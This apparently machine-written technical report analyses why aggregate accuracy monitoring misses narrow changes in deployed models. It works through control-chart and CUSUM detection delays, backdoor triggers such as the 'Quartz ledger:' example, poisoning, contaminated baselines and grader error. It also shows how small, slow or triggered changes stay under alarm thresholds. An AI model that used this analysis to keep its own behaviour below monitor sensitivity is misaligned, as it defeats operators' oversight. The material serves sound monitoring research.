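# Limits of aggregate performance monitoring for detecting targeted behavioral change in deployed models

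## What accuracy monitoring compares, and which changes are narrow

Aggregate performance monitoring tracks a single average, such as accuracy or error rate, for a machine-learning model in live use and raises an alarm when that average moves from its earlier level. The average over all monitored cases is the aggregate metric, and the earlier level is the baseline. Operators need some monitoring of this kind because a model can keep returning well-formed answers while those answers get worse, without triggering a software error. A single average works fairly well for detecting a large decline that affects every input. A narrow change, which affects only a small share of inputs, may hardly move the average even if the change matters a great deal to the people it affects.

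### From cases to an alarm

Cases arrive, say patient records or customers' questions, and the model produces an output for each. For some of the cases the operator later learns the correct answer, called the label, or has a person or a second model grade the output. The operator averages the results over a day, or over the last few thousand cases, and compares the average with the baseline. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of how clinical models degrade, write the alarm rule as an inequality. In slightly different notation it is:

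accuracy now < accuracy at baseline − t

The baseline accuracy is measured on validation data, the labeled cases that developers hold back to check a model. Someone has to choose the margin t. Control charts, the statistical version of this rule, base it on how much the average varies by chance.

The rule needs labels, which are scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, reports that performance monitoring mostly means comparing predictions with true labels. Checks on the distribution of the data need no labels, but they can pick up shifts that don't affect performance. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after three workshops and a review of 87 papers, describes labels after deployment as often late, costly or missing. In practice,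 "all monitored cases" therefore means the labeled or graded ones, usually a fraction of the traffic. Workshop participants also asked how to set a first baseline and how far a metric should depart from it before anyone acts.

*Who Drifted* (2026) describes how, when a second model does the grading, an update to that model can shift every score and make the monitored system appear to decline when it hasn't changed. The paper proposes using an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled items that the grading model scores once before monitoring starts and again later. Because the monitored system doesn't affect the anchor scores, a shift in them shows that the grader has changed.

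In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found little evidence of how well such alarms work in service. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live production. Checking a metric against a threshold is among the most common detection techniques in the review, while techniques that look for problems within particular subgroups get less attention. Most of what is known about the limits of an average therefore comes from statistical theory, simulation and controlled experiments.

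### Live traffic and fixed test sets

The monitored cases can come from live user traffic or from a fixed test set that the operator runs repeatedly. The same alarm rule applies to both, but they behave differently enough that results for one do not carry over to the other.

In live traffic, cases do not repeat, and the mix of cases keeps changing. The error rate may rise because the model got worse or because this week's questions were harder. The mix can also depend on the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users write different prompts for different models, so comparing two models on a common set of prompts and comparing them in live use estimate different quantities, and may rank the models differently. If people give a better model harder writing tasks, its live error rate may not fall.

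A fixed test set keeps the inputs the same, so any change in the average must come from the model, randomness in its outputs, or the grader. Its labels exist from the start, and the operator can compare two runs item by item and count the answers that flipped, which is the starting point of the tests in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026). However, a kind of input that is missing from the test set does not affect the average, no matter how common it becomes among users. For these reasons, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) assigns fixed sets to catching known kinds of failure before deployment and live monitoring to catching unanticipated ones.

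### Drift, poisoning and backdoors

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Guan and colleagues give medical examples: a model trained on elderly patients starts to serve younger ones, a disease becomes far more common during an outbreak, or new clinical guidelines attach a different diagnosis to the same patient features. Drift can occur without anyone intending it and without any change to the model's parameters.

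Poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data to change what a model learns. In one example from NIST's (2025) survey of attacks on machine learning, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail and tried to mislead its spam filter, which kept learning from the mail it received. The survey distinguishes indiscriminate poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs, from targeted poisoning, which changes its output on a small number of chosen inputs. A variant called subpopulation poisoning degrades results for a whole group that shares certain features. Standard metrics such as accuracy usually reveal indiscriminate poisoning because the drop is large. For targeted and subpopulation poisoning, NIST lists defenses such as access control, cleaning the training data and recording where the data came from, but does not list accuracy monitoring.

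A backdoor is a hidden behavior planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small language model trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some of the training examples, however, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question and the target answer agrees with the user's suggestion. After training, when a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the phrase precedes the question.

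Researchers describe such a model with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right, here ordinary capital-city questions. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears, here repeating the wrong suggestion after "Quartz ledger:". The attacker wants an attack success rate near 100% and unchanged clean accuracy because, as Khilar notes, an owner would notice a wrecked model. An operator whose traffic contains no triggers measures only clean accuracy, which the attacker has tried to keep the same.

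### The arithmetic of a narrow change

Let ρ be the affected share, the fraction of monitored cases on which behavior has changed. Suppose the model's error rate within that share goes from e₀ to e₁, while everything else stays as it was. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the error inside the share and the error outside it. The outside part is the same before and after, so it drops out of the difference, and what remains is the aggregate shift δ:

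δ = ρ × (e₁ − e₀)

Suppose a model fails on 10% of cases in every part of its traffic. If it starts to fail on every case from the users who make up 1% of that traffic, its overall error rate rises by 0.01 × (1.00 − 0.10) = 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points, from 10% to 10.9%.

A set of 10,000 graded cases would contain about 1,000 errors before the change and 1,090 after it. In a batch of 1,000, the expected count rises from 100 to 109, but chance alone gives that count a standard deviation of about 9.5, so one batch of that size is not enough to tell whether the error rate has changed.

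The identity also caps δ at ρ × (1 − e₀), because the error rate within the affected share cannot exceed 100%. With e₀ at 10%, a complete failure that affects one case in 10,000 raises the average error rate by only 0.009 percentage points. A harmless slip and a dangerous piece of advice each count as one error, so the average does not reflect severity. If the metric does not register the new behavior as an error at all, e₁ equals e₀ and the average does not change, even when ρ is large.

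The value of δ also doesn't show how the change is spread across the traffic. The average error rate would rise 0.9 points, to 10.9%, if the model failed completely on 1% of the traffic, got nine points worse on a tenth of it, or got 0.9 points worse on all of it. An operator might reasonably shut the system down in the first case and ignore the last.

Narrow changes take three forms that recur throughout the evidence, and they frustrate the average in different ways.

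When results worsen for a subgroup, the affected cases share an attribute that an operator could in principle look up, such as an age band, a hospital or a language. If the operator groups cases by that attribute, they can compute a separate average for the subgroup, where ρ is 1 and the full change is visible. However, it is hard to know which attribute to use and to have enough labels within the subgroup.

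The inputs affected by a triggered behavior have a common feature that the attacker chose, and the operator would have to guess it. The fraction of traffic that carries the trigger, ρ, also depends on when people choose to use it, so it may be zero for months and then jump in a day.

A gradual change is narrow in time, at least at first. Either ρ or the error within the share rises slowly, so neighboring periods differ little. If the 1% in the example fails a little more each day until it fails completely after 90 days, the average error rises by about a hundredth of a percentage point a day. Guan and colleagues write that in clinical models, a sudden drop in performance registers as an anomaly, while a gradual one may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring.

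These forms overlap. A subgroup's results can decay slowly, and subpopulation poisoning produces by attack what drift produces by accident.

### When gains hide losses

The identity above assumed that nothing changed outside the affected share. In a real update many things change at once, and the shift becomes a sum over all the groups of cases that moved:

δ = ρ₁ × change₁ + ρ₂ × change₂ + …

The terms can have opposite signs and cancel out. In the running example, the update makes the model fail completely on 1% of its traffic. Suppose it also cuts the error rate on the other 99% from 10% to about 9.1%, which is an ordinary improvement. Overall error is then still 10%, so no alarm based on the average can detect the update.

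Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) measured cancellation directly in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*. They trained a four-billion-parameter language model on 256 medical questions, then tested it on science, common-sense and arithmetic questions that were not part of the training, with 512 items in each of four tasks. On average, 3.56% of the items went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore rose by only 0.05 percentage points, although about one item in fourteen had changed status. These figures rest on two training runs. They show that average accuracy can stay nearly constant while many individual answers change, but they do not establish harm to a particular set of users, because the paper does not show that the lost answers belong to any recognizable group of questions.

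Operators compress language models to run them more cheaply, by storing their numbers at lower precision or by deleting parts of the network, and they commonly check the result with an average score. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models and measured, among other things, the share of test items on which a model prefers a stereotyped answer. The overall share could stay stable while the preference grew for some demographic groups and shrank for others.

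Repairing a model for one subgroup can make it worse for another. In a health insurance prediction task, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) identified a subgroup for which the model's performance had declined. It then compared using a new model for that subgroup only with the standard practice of retraining on the new data and using the retrained model for everyone. Both helped the affected subgroup by about the same amount, but the general update worsened results for a different subgroup that the original model had served better. The overall average combines that gain and loss, so it would not show them separately.

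On a fixed test set, an operator can undo the cancellation by comparing each item's old and new answers, as Cho and colleagues did. This is not possible with live traffic, where the operator has no earlier answer to the same case.

### The contaminated baseline

So far we have assumed that the baseline reflects good behavior. Suppose instead that a company downloads a model that already has a backdoor, deploys it, and records the baseline during the first month. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs during that month and afterward. Monitoring therefore compares the backdoored model with itself on the same kind of traffic, so ρ and δ are both zero. Tightening the threshold or monitoring for longer does not help, because there is no difference to detect. This follows from the definition of a backdoor.

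The targeted behavior can affect average accuracy only once the trigger comes into use. ρ then rises from zero to the fraction of traffic that carries the trigger, and the earlier arithmetic applies. Since only the input has changed, an engineer who responds to the alarm by comparing the current model file with last month's will find the two identical.

A baseline from a model known to be clean would be of limited help, because a successful backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged. A clean model and a backdoored one can therefore score the same on any test that lacks the trigger. A baseline recorded during an attack would be worse. If triggered inputs already made up a steady 1% of the traffic when the company recorded its baseline, an error rate of 10.9% would count as normal. The average would change only when the attacker stopped, and the lower error rate would look like an improvement.

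Some narrow changes leave average accuracy unchanged, and others move it only slightly because they affect a small share of inputs. Which of these changes can an operator detect by monitoring the average, how soon after they begin, and how many false alarms must the operator accept to do so?

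## How the size of a change sets detection delay and false alarms

An operator who monitors an average error rate must choose the limit above which someone investigates. Lowering the limit catches problems sooner but causes more false alarms. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1920s, originally for quality control in factories. They can now calculate how quickly the best possible alarm detects a change of a given size, depending on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate.

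Suppose the operator in the running example labels 1,000 cases a day and errors occur independently. The error rate is 10% until the model abruptly starts to fail on every case in the affected share ρ, so the aggregate shift δ is 0.9ρ. The operator will accept one false alarm a year, so the false-alarm interval γ, the average number of cases between alarms when nothing has changed, is 365,000. The detection delay is the average number of cases between the change and the alarm it causes.

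### Testing each day on its own

The oldest method is the Shewhart chart, named after Walter Shewhart, who developed it for industrial quality control. It compares each new batch of data with a fixed limit. For a daily batch of n cases and a baseline error rate p, chance alone gives the day's error rate a standard deviation of

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the chart alarms when

today's error rate > p + L × σ

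In the example σ is about 0.95 percentage points. The operator chooses L, and with it the false-alarm interval.

Someone used to ordinary statistical tests might set L so that a day with no real change has a 5% chance of crossing the limit. That level limits the error of a single test, but a monitor runs a new test every day. Since each day is an independent draw, the average wait for a false alarm is 1/0.05 = 20 days, and the operator would investigate about 18 false alarms a year.

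Control charts therefore use much stricter limits. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses the conventional limits of three standard deviations on either side of the baseline. A batch from an unchanged process falls outside these limits with probability 0.27%, or about once in 370 batches.

The operator in the example only cares about increases, and can get close to one false alarm a year by alarming on any day with 128 or more errors. An unchanged model reaches that count about once in 400 days. After a change with ρ = 1%, the chance of reaching 128 on a given day rises to about 3.3%. The chart then takes about 30 days to alarm, because the count reaches 128 only when random variation adds enough errors to the real increase.

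The delay is long because the chart discards each day's result after testing it. Ten days in a row with 110 errors would be strong evidence of a change, but no single day crosses the limit. Parakulum and Li (2025), in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data*, make this criticism of a Shewhart chart for the times between failures in paired components. In their simulations, a chart that accumulated evidence did better in nearly every scenario. However, the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports that, for a given false-alarm rate, the Shewhart chart maximizes the probability of an alarm at the moment of the change, which suits an operator who mainly fears a sudden, large failure.

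A common fix is to add rules about patterns, such as raising an alarm when seven points in a row fall above the baseline. These rules shorten the delay in detecting small shifts, but according to the textbook chapter, they also make false alarms much more frequent.

### Carrying evidence forward

The exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA chart, blends each new value with the previous average. If x is today's error rate and λ is a weight between 0 and 1, the statistic is

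z today = λ × x today + (1 − λ) × z yesterday

The average starts at the baseline p. Once the chart has run for a while, it alarms when

z > p + L × σ × √(λ/(2 − λ))

The limit is somewhat tighter just after the start, because z has had less time to vary. With λ = 0.2, yesterday's result counts for 80% as much as today's, and the square root equals one third. Averaging therefore cuts the noise to a third of its daily size, but z eventually moves by the full size of a lasting shift. With λ = 1, the formula reduces to the Shewhart chart.

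CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up evidence case by case. The operator first specifies the change to look for, here a rise in the error rate from p to p₁ = p + δ. Each case then gets a score, the logarithm of how much more likely its result is after the change than before:

score of an error = ln(p₁/p)

score of a correct answer = ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p))

The running total is

W now = max(0, W before + score)

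and the chart alarms when W reaches the threshold h.

For the 1% change, an error scores about +0.086 and a correct answer about −0.010. Correct answers are nine times as common, so the total falls by about 0.43 a day on average while the model is unchanged. After the change, it rises by about 0.44 a day. Random variation in the daily movement is about 0.9, twice the size of either average change, so a couple of weeks of data can give strong evidence of a change even though a single day gives little.

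The floor at zero keeps a good year from building up a large negative total that a later change would have to cancel before the chart could alarm. Xie and colleagues show that resetting at zero is equivalent to testing every possible starting date for the change and keeping the one that fits the data best, so the operator does not need to know when the change began.

The textbook chapter applies the three charts to a short simulated series with a standard deviation of 5. The mean rises from 50 to about 56.5 after the seventh value. The Shewhart chart gives no alarm in the eight values that follow, while the EWMA chart alarms on the third of them and the CUSUM chart on the fifth. One series may not be representative, so the chapter also calculates the average waits before an alarm. The table gives these waits in numbers of observations, for charts that detect shifts in both directions.

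| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

In the running example, a change with ρ = 1% raises the day's expected errors by nine, or 0.95 standard deviations, which is close to the row for a shift of 1. For a shift of that size, CUSUM and EWMA detect the change about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. For a shift of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster, so some operators run it alongside CUSUM.

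The chapter also describes starting the CUSUM total at h/2 instead of zero just after a repair, when the fault may still be there. This cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, but it also shortens the average time to a false alarm from 465 observations to 430. An operator could do the same after each model update.

### What Page, Lorden and Moustakides showed

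The statistician E. S. Page introduced CUSUM in 1954. He also proposed measuring the average time to a false alarm and the average time to detect a real change, and these two measures still define the problem. He arrived at CUSUM by intuition, without proof that it was the best method available.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, supplied the first proof of that kind. His criterion is deliberately pessimistic. Among all alarm rules with a false-alarm interval of at least γ, he looked for the one with the shortest average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the least helpful data. For CUSUM this means a change that arrives when the total stands at zero. Lorden showed that as γ grows, the delay of the best possible rule approaches

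delay ≈ ln γ / D

and that CUSUM achieves it. D is the information per case, the average score of a case after the change. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, sets out the argument. It begins with a simpler test that starts at one particular case, adds up scores with no floor, and alarms if the total ever reaches h. If nothing has changed, the probability that this test ever alarms is at most e^−h. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new copy of the test at every case and alarming as soon as any copy does. Lorden proved that CUSUM therefore has a false-alarm interval of at least e^h, and that its delay is no longer than that of the copy that started when the change did. That copy gains D per case on average, so it needs roughly h/D cases to reach the threshold. Setting h = ln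 γ gives the formula.

The harder half of the proof shows that no other rule can do better in the limit. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that CUSUM is optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ, not only in the limit, when h is set to give a false-alarm interval of exactly γ.

Xie and colleagues report that the bound's leading term, ln γ / D, stays the same under a less strict criterion that averages over the data before the change instead of assuming the worst history, as Lorden did. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, an alternative to CUSUM, adds up the evidence for all possible starting dates of the change instead of using only the date with the strongest evidence. It can be faster than CUSUM when the change comes late, but its delay also grows as ln γ / D. An operator therefore gains little by looking for a better formula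 to apply to the same data.

The bound covers every rule that uses only the sequence of right and wrong answers. If the operator also records which customer, language or clinic each case came from, D is larger and the bound changes.

### Why a tenth of the share gives a hundredth of the information

For a change in an error rate from p to p₁, the information per case is

D = p₁ × ln(p₁/p) + (1 − p₁) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p))

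When the shift δ is small compared with p, this is close to

D ≈ δ² / (2p(1 − p))

The square arises because a smaller shift weakens the evidence in two ways. The number of extra errors falls in proportion to δ, and each error is also weaker evidence of a change, because its score is roughly δ/p.

The aggregate shift δ is proportional to the affected share ρ, and D is roughly proportional to δ², so cutting ρ tenfold cuts D about a hundredfold. In the running example δ = 0.9ρ, which gives D ≈ 4.5ρ². Each case then provides on average about 0.00044 units of information at ρ = 1%, and about 0.0000045 at ρ = 0.1%.

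Averaging causes most of this loss. When a group's error rate jumps from 10% to 100%, each case from that group adds ln 10, or about 2.3 units, of evidence. If the group makes up 10 of 1,000 daily cases, a chart of that group alone gains about 23 units a day, compared with 0.44 for a chart of all 1,000 cases.

The baseline error rate matters too, because ordinary errors hide new ones. If the model normally failed on 1% of cases instead of 10%, each case would provide about nine times as much information about a complete failure on 1% of traffic. At the same rate of one false alarm a year, the best CUSUM would detect that failure in under two days. This is a reason to count a rare, specific failure, such as a dangerous dosage, rather than every kind of mistake. When failures are very rare, industrial engineers often chart the time between them. Parakulum and Li note that conventional charts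 may be inadequate for processes with such rare failures.

### When the delay approaches the false-alarm interval

Lorden's formula describes the limit in which the change stays fixed and γ grows without bound. For a narrow change in a real deployment, γ is fixed and D is tiny, so the formula gives absurdly long delays. For ρ = 0.01%, it gives a delay of about 780 years for a chart that raises a false alarm every year.

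Better formulas exist. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, set out the known exact results for data that arrive as a continuous stream. With D as the information per unit of time, they are:

γ = (e^h − h − 1) / D

delay = (e^−h + h − 1) / D

For separate cases, these equations are approximations, which are good when a single case changes the total only slightly, as here. The operator solves the first equation for h and substitutes the result into the second.

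When the threshold h is large, the false-alarm interval γ grows exponentially with h, because an unchanged model's CUSUM statistic has to reach h against a steady downward trend. The delay grows only in proportion to h, because the statistic trends upward after a real change. CUSUM is useful because of this difference. In this range the delay is close to (ln(γD) − 1)/D, where the numerator depends on γD, the information that arrives in one false-alarm interval, rather than on γ alone.

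When h is small, e^h − h − 1 and e^−h + h − 1 are both close to h²/2, so the delay and the false-alarm interval are almost equal. This happens when γ × D, the information gathered over a whole false-alarm interval, is well below one unit.

The table applies the formulas to the running example. Each row assumes a CUSUM tuned to exactly the change that occurs, with h set to give one false alarm a year.

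| Affected share ρ | Aggregate shift δ, in percentage points | Information per case D | γ × D | Lorden's ln γ / D | CUSUM delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.037 | 13,000 | 0.35 days | about a quarter of a day |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.00044 | 160 | 29 days | 9 days |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.0000045 | 1.6 | 7.8 years | 143 days |
| 0.01% | 0.009 | 0.000000045 | 0.016 | 780 years | 325 days |

A change that affects 10% of the traffic triggers an alarm after about 230 cases, well within the first day. A change that affects 1% takes nine days to detect, compared with 30 for the daily Shewhart chart at a similar false-alarm interval. Lorden's formula gives 29 days for the 1% change because it sets the threshold h at ln γ, or 12.8. That threshold would produce a false alarm only about once in 2,300 years, but a threshold of about 5.1 is enough to limit false alarms to one a year.

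The 325-day delay in the last row is only slightly shorter than the 365 days the chart would take, on average, to raise a false alarm if nothing had changed. If the operator resets the chart after each alarm and runs it for ten years, an unchanged model would set it off about 10 times, and a model that fails on one case in 10,000 would set it off about 11 times. An engineer who receives one of those alarms therefore learns almost nothing about whether the model has changed. At ρ = 0.1%, the changed model would set off about 25 alarms, so a single alarm is some evidence of a problem, but still weak. At ρ = 1%, it would set off nearly 400.

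Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) prove in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that when the size of a change scales with the alarm budget, even the optimal detector's delay can grow in proportion to the interval between false alarms, rather than to the logarithm of that interval.

Accepting more false alarms shortens the detection delay, and this works reasonably well for the 1% change. Allowing one false alarm a month instead of one a year cuts the delay from nine days to about four, while allowing only one a decade raises it to about 15. For the 0.1% change, allowing one a month cuts the delay from 143 days to 22. But false alarms then come every 30 days, so a real change makes alarms only about 1.4 times as frequent, compared with 2.5 times when the operator allows one false alarm a year, and each alarm is weaker evidence that the model has changed.

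More labels add information, so they can shorten the delay without raising the false alarm rate, which a lower threshold cannot do. With 10,000 labeled cases a day and the false alarm rate held at one a year, the delay for the 0.1% change falls from 143 days to about 46.

### What the ideal chart leaves out

These delays are the shortest an operator could expect from monitoring the average. They assume that the operator knows the baseline exactly, knows the size of the change in advance, and immediately has a correct label for every monitored case. They also assume that cases are independent and that the change is sudden. A gradual change provides less information at the start.

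CUSUM needs an assumed size of change to calculate its scores, but in practice nobody knows the size beforehand. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, notes that a chart tuned to small shifts reacts slowly to large ones, and vice versa. In the running example, guessing too high adds much more delay than guessing too low. Suppose the operator tunes the chart to an affected share of 10% and the true share is 1%. The total keeps drifting downward even after the change, because the new error rate of 10.9% is closer to the baseline of 10% than to the 19% the chart is tuned to detect. Only a chance run of errors can then set off the alarm, which takes about 66 days on average instead of nine. A chart tuned to 1% detects a 10% share in a little over half a day instead of a quarter of a day, so an operator who has to guess is better off guessing low.

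A more flexible alternative, the generalized likelihood ratio version of CUSUM, tests many possible sizes of change at once and uses whichever best fits the data so far. Lorden proved that it also reaches the limiting delay ln γ / D, whatever the true size is. Xie and colleagues point out that the operator usually cannot update this statistic from its previous value alone, so practical versions use only a limited window of recent data. The EWMA chart avoids this problem because it needs no model of the change, but the operator still has to choose λ.

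The baseline is also an estimate. In the example, a month of data contains 30,000 cases, which gives the estimated error rate a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points. This is nearly twice the change in the aggregate error rate that a complete failure on 0.1% of the traffic would cause. If the baseline estimate is 0.17 points too low, an unchanged model will permanently look worse than its baseline, and false alarms will occur more often than the operator planned.

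Real cases also tend to fail together. One user may ask ten similar questions, or one faulty document may spoil many answers. If cases come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between the results of any two cases in a group, the variance of the daily error count rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The daily Shewhart chart with its limit at 128 errors would then give a false alarm roughly every eight weeks instead of about every 400 days. Raising the limit to compensate lengthens the delay. Traditional CUSUM charts assume independence too, as Parakulum and Li note. Xie and colleagues describe a version for dependent data that scores each case given all earlier cases, and its delay again has the form ln γ divided by an information rate. To use it, however, the operator needs a model of how cases depend on one another, both before and after the change.

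Seasonal swings are more difficult to handle. If harder questions at the start of a school year raise the error rate by 0.9 points, the record of right and wrong answers can look just like the record from a complete failure on 1% of the traffic, and no threshold separates the two. The operator has to either adjust the baseline for the season, which requires knowing the swing's usual size, or use information other than the average.

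### Missing labels, late labels and graders who err

The formulas count only labeled cases. If the operator in the example can label only a random tenth of the 1,000 daily cases, the delay for the 1% change rises from nine days to about 47. The increase is less than tenfold because fewer cases a year mean fewer chances of a false alarm, so the operator can lower the threshold.

That calculation assumes that labels are missing at random. Often, whether a case gets a label depends on who complains, who returns for a follow-up appointment or which cases a reviewer finds easy to judge. If cases in the affected group are half as likely as others to get a label, the affected share among labeled cases drops from 1% to about 0.5%. The information per labeled case falls to a quarter, and the delay grows to about 26 days even though the operator still labels 1,000 cases a day. If the group never gets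 labels, the measured error rate does not change. Detection therefore depends on the affected share among labeled cases, which may differ from the share of users who are harmed.

If the correct label arrives 30 days after the case, as it might with a medical outcome or a loan repayment, every delay in the table grows by 30 days. For a change that affects 10% of traffic, nearly the whole wait is then for labels, so a better chart would not help. For a change that affects 0.1%, most of the wait is still the 143 days needed to accumulate evidence.

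Graders make mistakes in both directions. Let sensitivity be the share of real errors that the grader marks as errors, and specificity the share of correct answers that the grader passes. The error rate on the operator's chart is then

recorded error rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

If p rises by δ and the grader stays the same, the recorded rate rises by only

recorded shift = δ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

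The factor is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one who marks answers at random. With random marking, no change in the model can affect the chart.

For a grader with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the factor is 0.7, so the 0.9-point shift becomes 0.63 points. The recorded baseline error rate also rises from 10% to 17%, because the grader rejects some correct answers, and these make up more than half of the recorded errors. The smaller shift and the added noise cut the information per case to less than a third. The detection delay for the 1% change grows from nine days to about 22. If this grader also labels only a tenth of the cases, the delay reaches about 88 days.

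The factor applies only if the grader is equally accurate on affected and unaffected cases. A narrow change can easily violate that condition, because the new failures may be fluent, confident answers on a specialist subject, which a general grader tends to accept. Suppose the grader passes them all. Before the change, it marked 17% of the affected group's answers as errors, some correctly and some not. Afterward it marks none. The overall recorded error rate therefore falls slightly when the model starts to fail, and a chart designed to detect increases moves further from an alarm.

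## Slow changes and baselines that move

The delays calculated so far assume that a model starts to fail all at once, but many changes build up slowly. For example, as a treatment guideline spreads from hospital to hospital, the model gets a few more cases wrong each week. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes two forms of slow change. In gradual drift, old and new kinds of case alternate, and the new kind becomes more common. In incremental drift, the data pass through intermediate stages. Roughly, gradual drift increases the share of cases affected, while incremental drift increases the error rate among them.

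### A steady rise against a fixed baseline

Suppose the error rate rises by a constant amount b with each case, so that after t cases it is p + bt. In the running example, let the affected share grow from zero to 1% over 90 days, with the model failing on every affected case. The error rate then climbs from 10% to 10.9% over 90,000 labeled cases, so b is 0.0000001 per case, or 0.01 percentage points a day.

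As before, a case that arrives when the shift is δ adds about δ²/(2σ²) units of evidence, where σ² = p(1 − p), or 0.09 in the example. At the t-th case the shift is bt, so that case adds b²t²/(2σ²). The sum of t² over the first T cases is about T³/3, which gives

evidence after T cases ≈ b²T³ / (6σ²)

The chart alarms when the evidence reaches the threshold h. Solving for T gives

T ≈ (6σ²h / b²)^(1/3)

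Most of the evidence comes late because the total grows with the cube of time. It reaches about 0.5 units by day 30, 4 by day 60 and 13.5 by day 90. If the error rate rises half as fast, T grows by a factor of about 1.6.

The formula is an approximation for a chart tuned to the ramp. Such a chart scores each case against the error rate expected if a rise of exactly this speed had begun on some earlier date. The theory comes from Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, who proved that the best possible delay approaches the time at which the accumulated evidence reaches ln γ as false alarms become very rare. They assumed a known, stable baseline and independent cases.

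In the example, ln γ is 12.8 and the formula gives a delay of 88 days, compared with the nine days it took to detect the same failure arriving all at once. Liang and colleagues also proved that a threshold of ln γ keeps false alarms to at most one a year, but it is probably stricter than necessary. The chart for a sudden 1% change needed a threshold of only about 5.1, which gives 65 days in the formula. The true delay is probably closer to 65 days than 88, because the scores for neighboring starting dates rise and fall together, which leaves fewer independent chances of a false alarm.

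The slow version also does more harm before anyone notices. By day 65 the model has made about 210 extra errors among the labeled cases, compared with about 80 in the nine days after a sudden failure.

A ramp chart is harder to run than an ordinary CUSUM. Liang and colleagues give a short numerical example in which one new observation moves the best-fitting starting date earlier. As with the generalized likelihood ratio version of CUSUM, the operator therefore has to keep a window of recent cases, at least as long as the expected delay. An operator who keeps only the last month of results cannot run this chart on a 90-day ramp. The operator also has to know the speed of the rise or search over many possible speeds, and the paper shows that such a search can reach the same limiting delay.

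An ordinary CUSUM tuned to a sudden 1% change is a reasonable substitute here. Its total tends to drift downward until about day 45, when the error rate passes the midpoint between 10% and 10.9%, and then climbs faster and faster. Without random variation, it would reach the threshold of 5.1 at about day 77, but random variation will often push it over sooner.

Neither chart is much use for detecting a smaller ramp. If the share grows to only 0.1% over the 90 days, the evidence totals about 0.14 units by the end, far below any usable threshold.

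### When the baseline follows the data

These calculations compare every case with the error rate before the rise began. Many monitors, including some that track language-model services, instead use a rolling baseline recomputed from recent data. Suppose the operator compares the latest week with the week 14 days earlier. During the ramp, their error rates differ by 14 × 0.01 = 0.14 percentage points. Each week contains 7,000 labeled cases, so the difference has a standard error of about 0.5 points.

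| Day of the ramp | Error rate | Rise since the start, in points | Expected difference between the two weeks, in points | Evidence against a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.3% | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 10.6% | 0.6 | 0.14 | 4.0 |
| 90 | 10.9% | 0.9 | 0.14 | 13.5 |

Every weekly comparison looks normal. About 0.13% of comparisons would exceed a limit of three standard errors for an unchanged model, and about 0.32% would for the declining model. If the decline continued at this speed for a year, the error rate would reach 13.65%, but the expected difference between the two weeks being compared would still be 0.14 points.

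A rolling baseline also limits how long a sudden change can be detected. After a complete failure starts on 1% of traffic, the difference between the two weeks grows to 0.9 points (only about 1.8 standard errors), stays there for a week, and returns to zero by day 21. The baseline then has the same degraded error rate as the current week, so an operator who missed the change will not find it by repeating the comparison.

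The Page–Hinkley test, a popular drift detector, is mathematically a CUSUM chart. It subtracts a baseline mean and a small allowance from each result, then adds up the differences. Two charts may share this formula but use different baselines, which can be easy to overlook. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) points out that quality engineers typically take the mean from a target or from preliminary data, while drift-detection researchers most often use the average of all data so far, including the newest observation.

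When the baseline is a running average, a slow change raises the baseline too, so comparing the two understates the change. If 90 stable days come before the ramp, the average has risen by about 0.22 points when the error rate has risen by 0.9, which hides about a quarter of the increase. If the ramp begins on the first day of monitoring, half of the increase is hidden.

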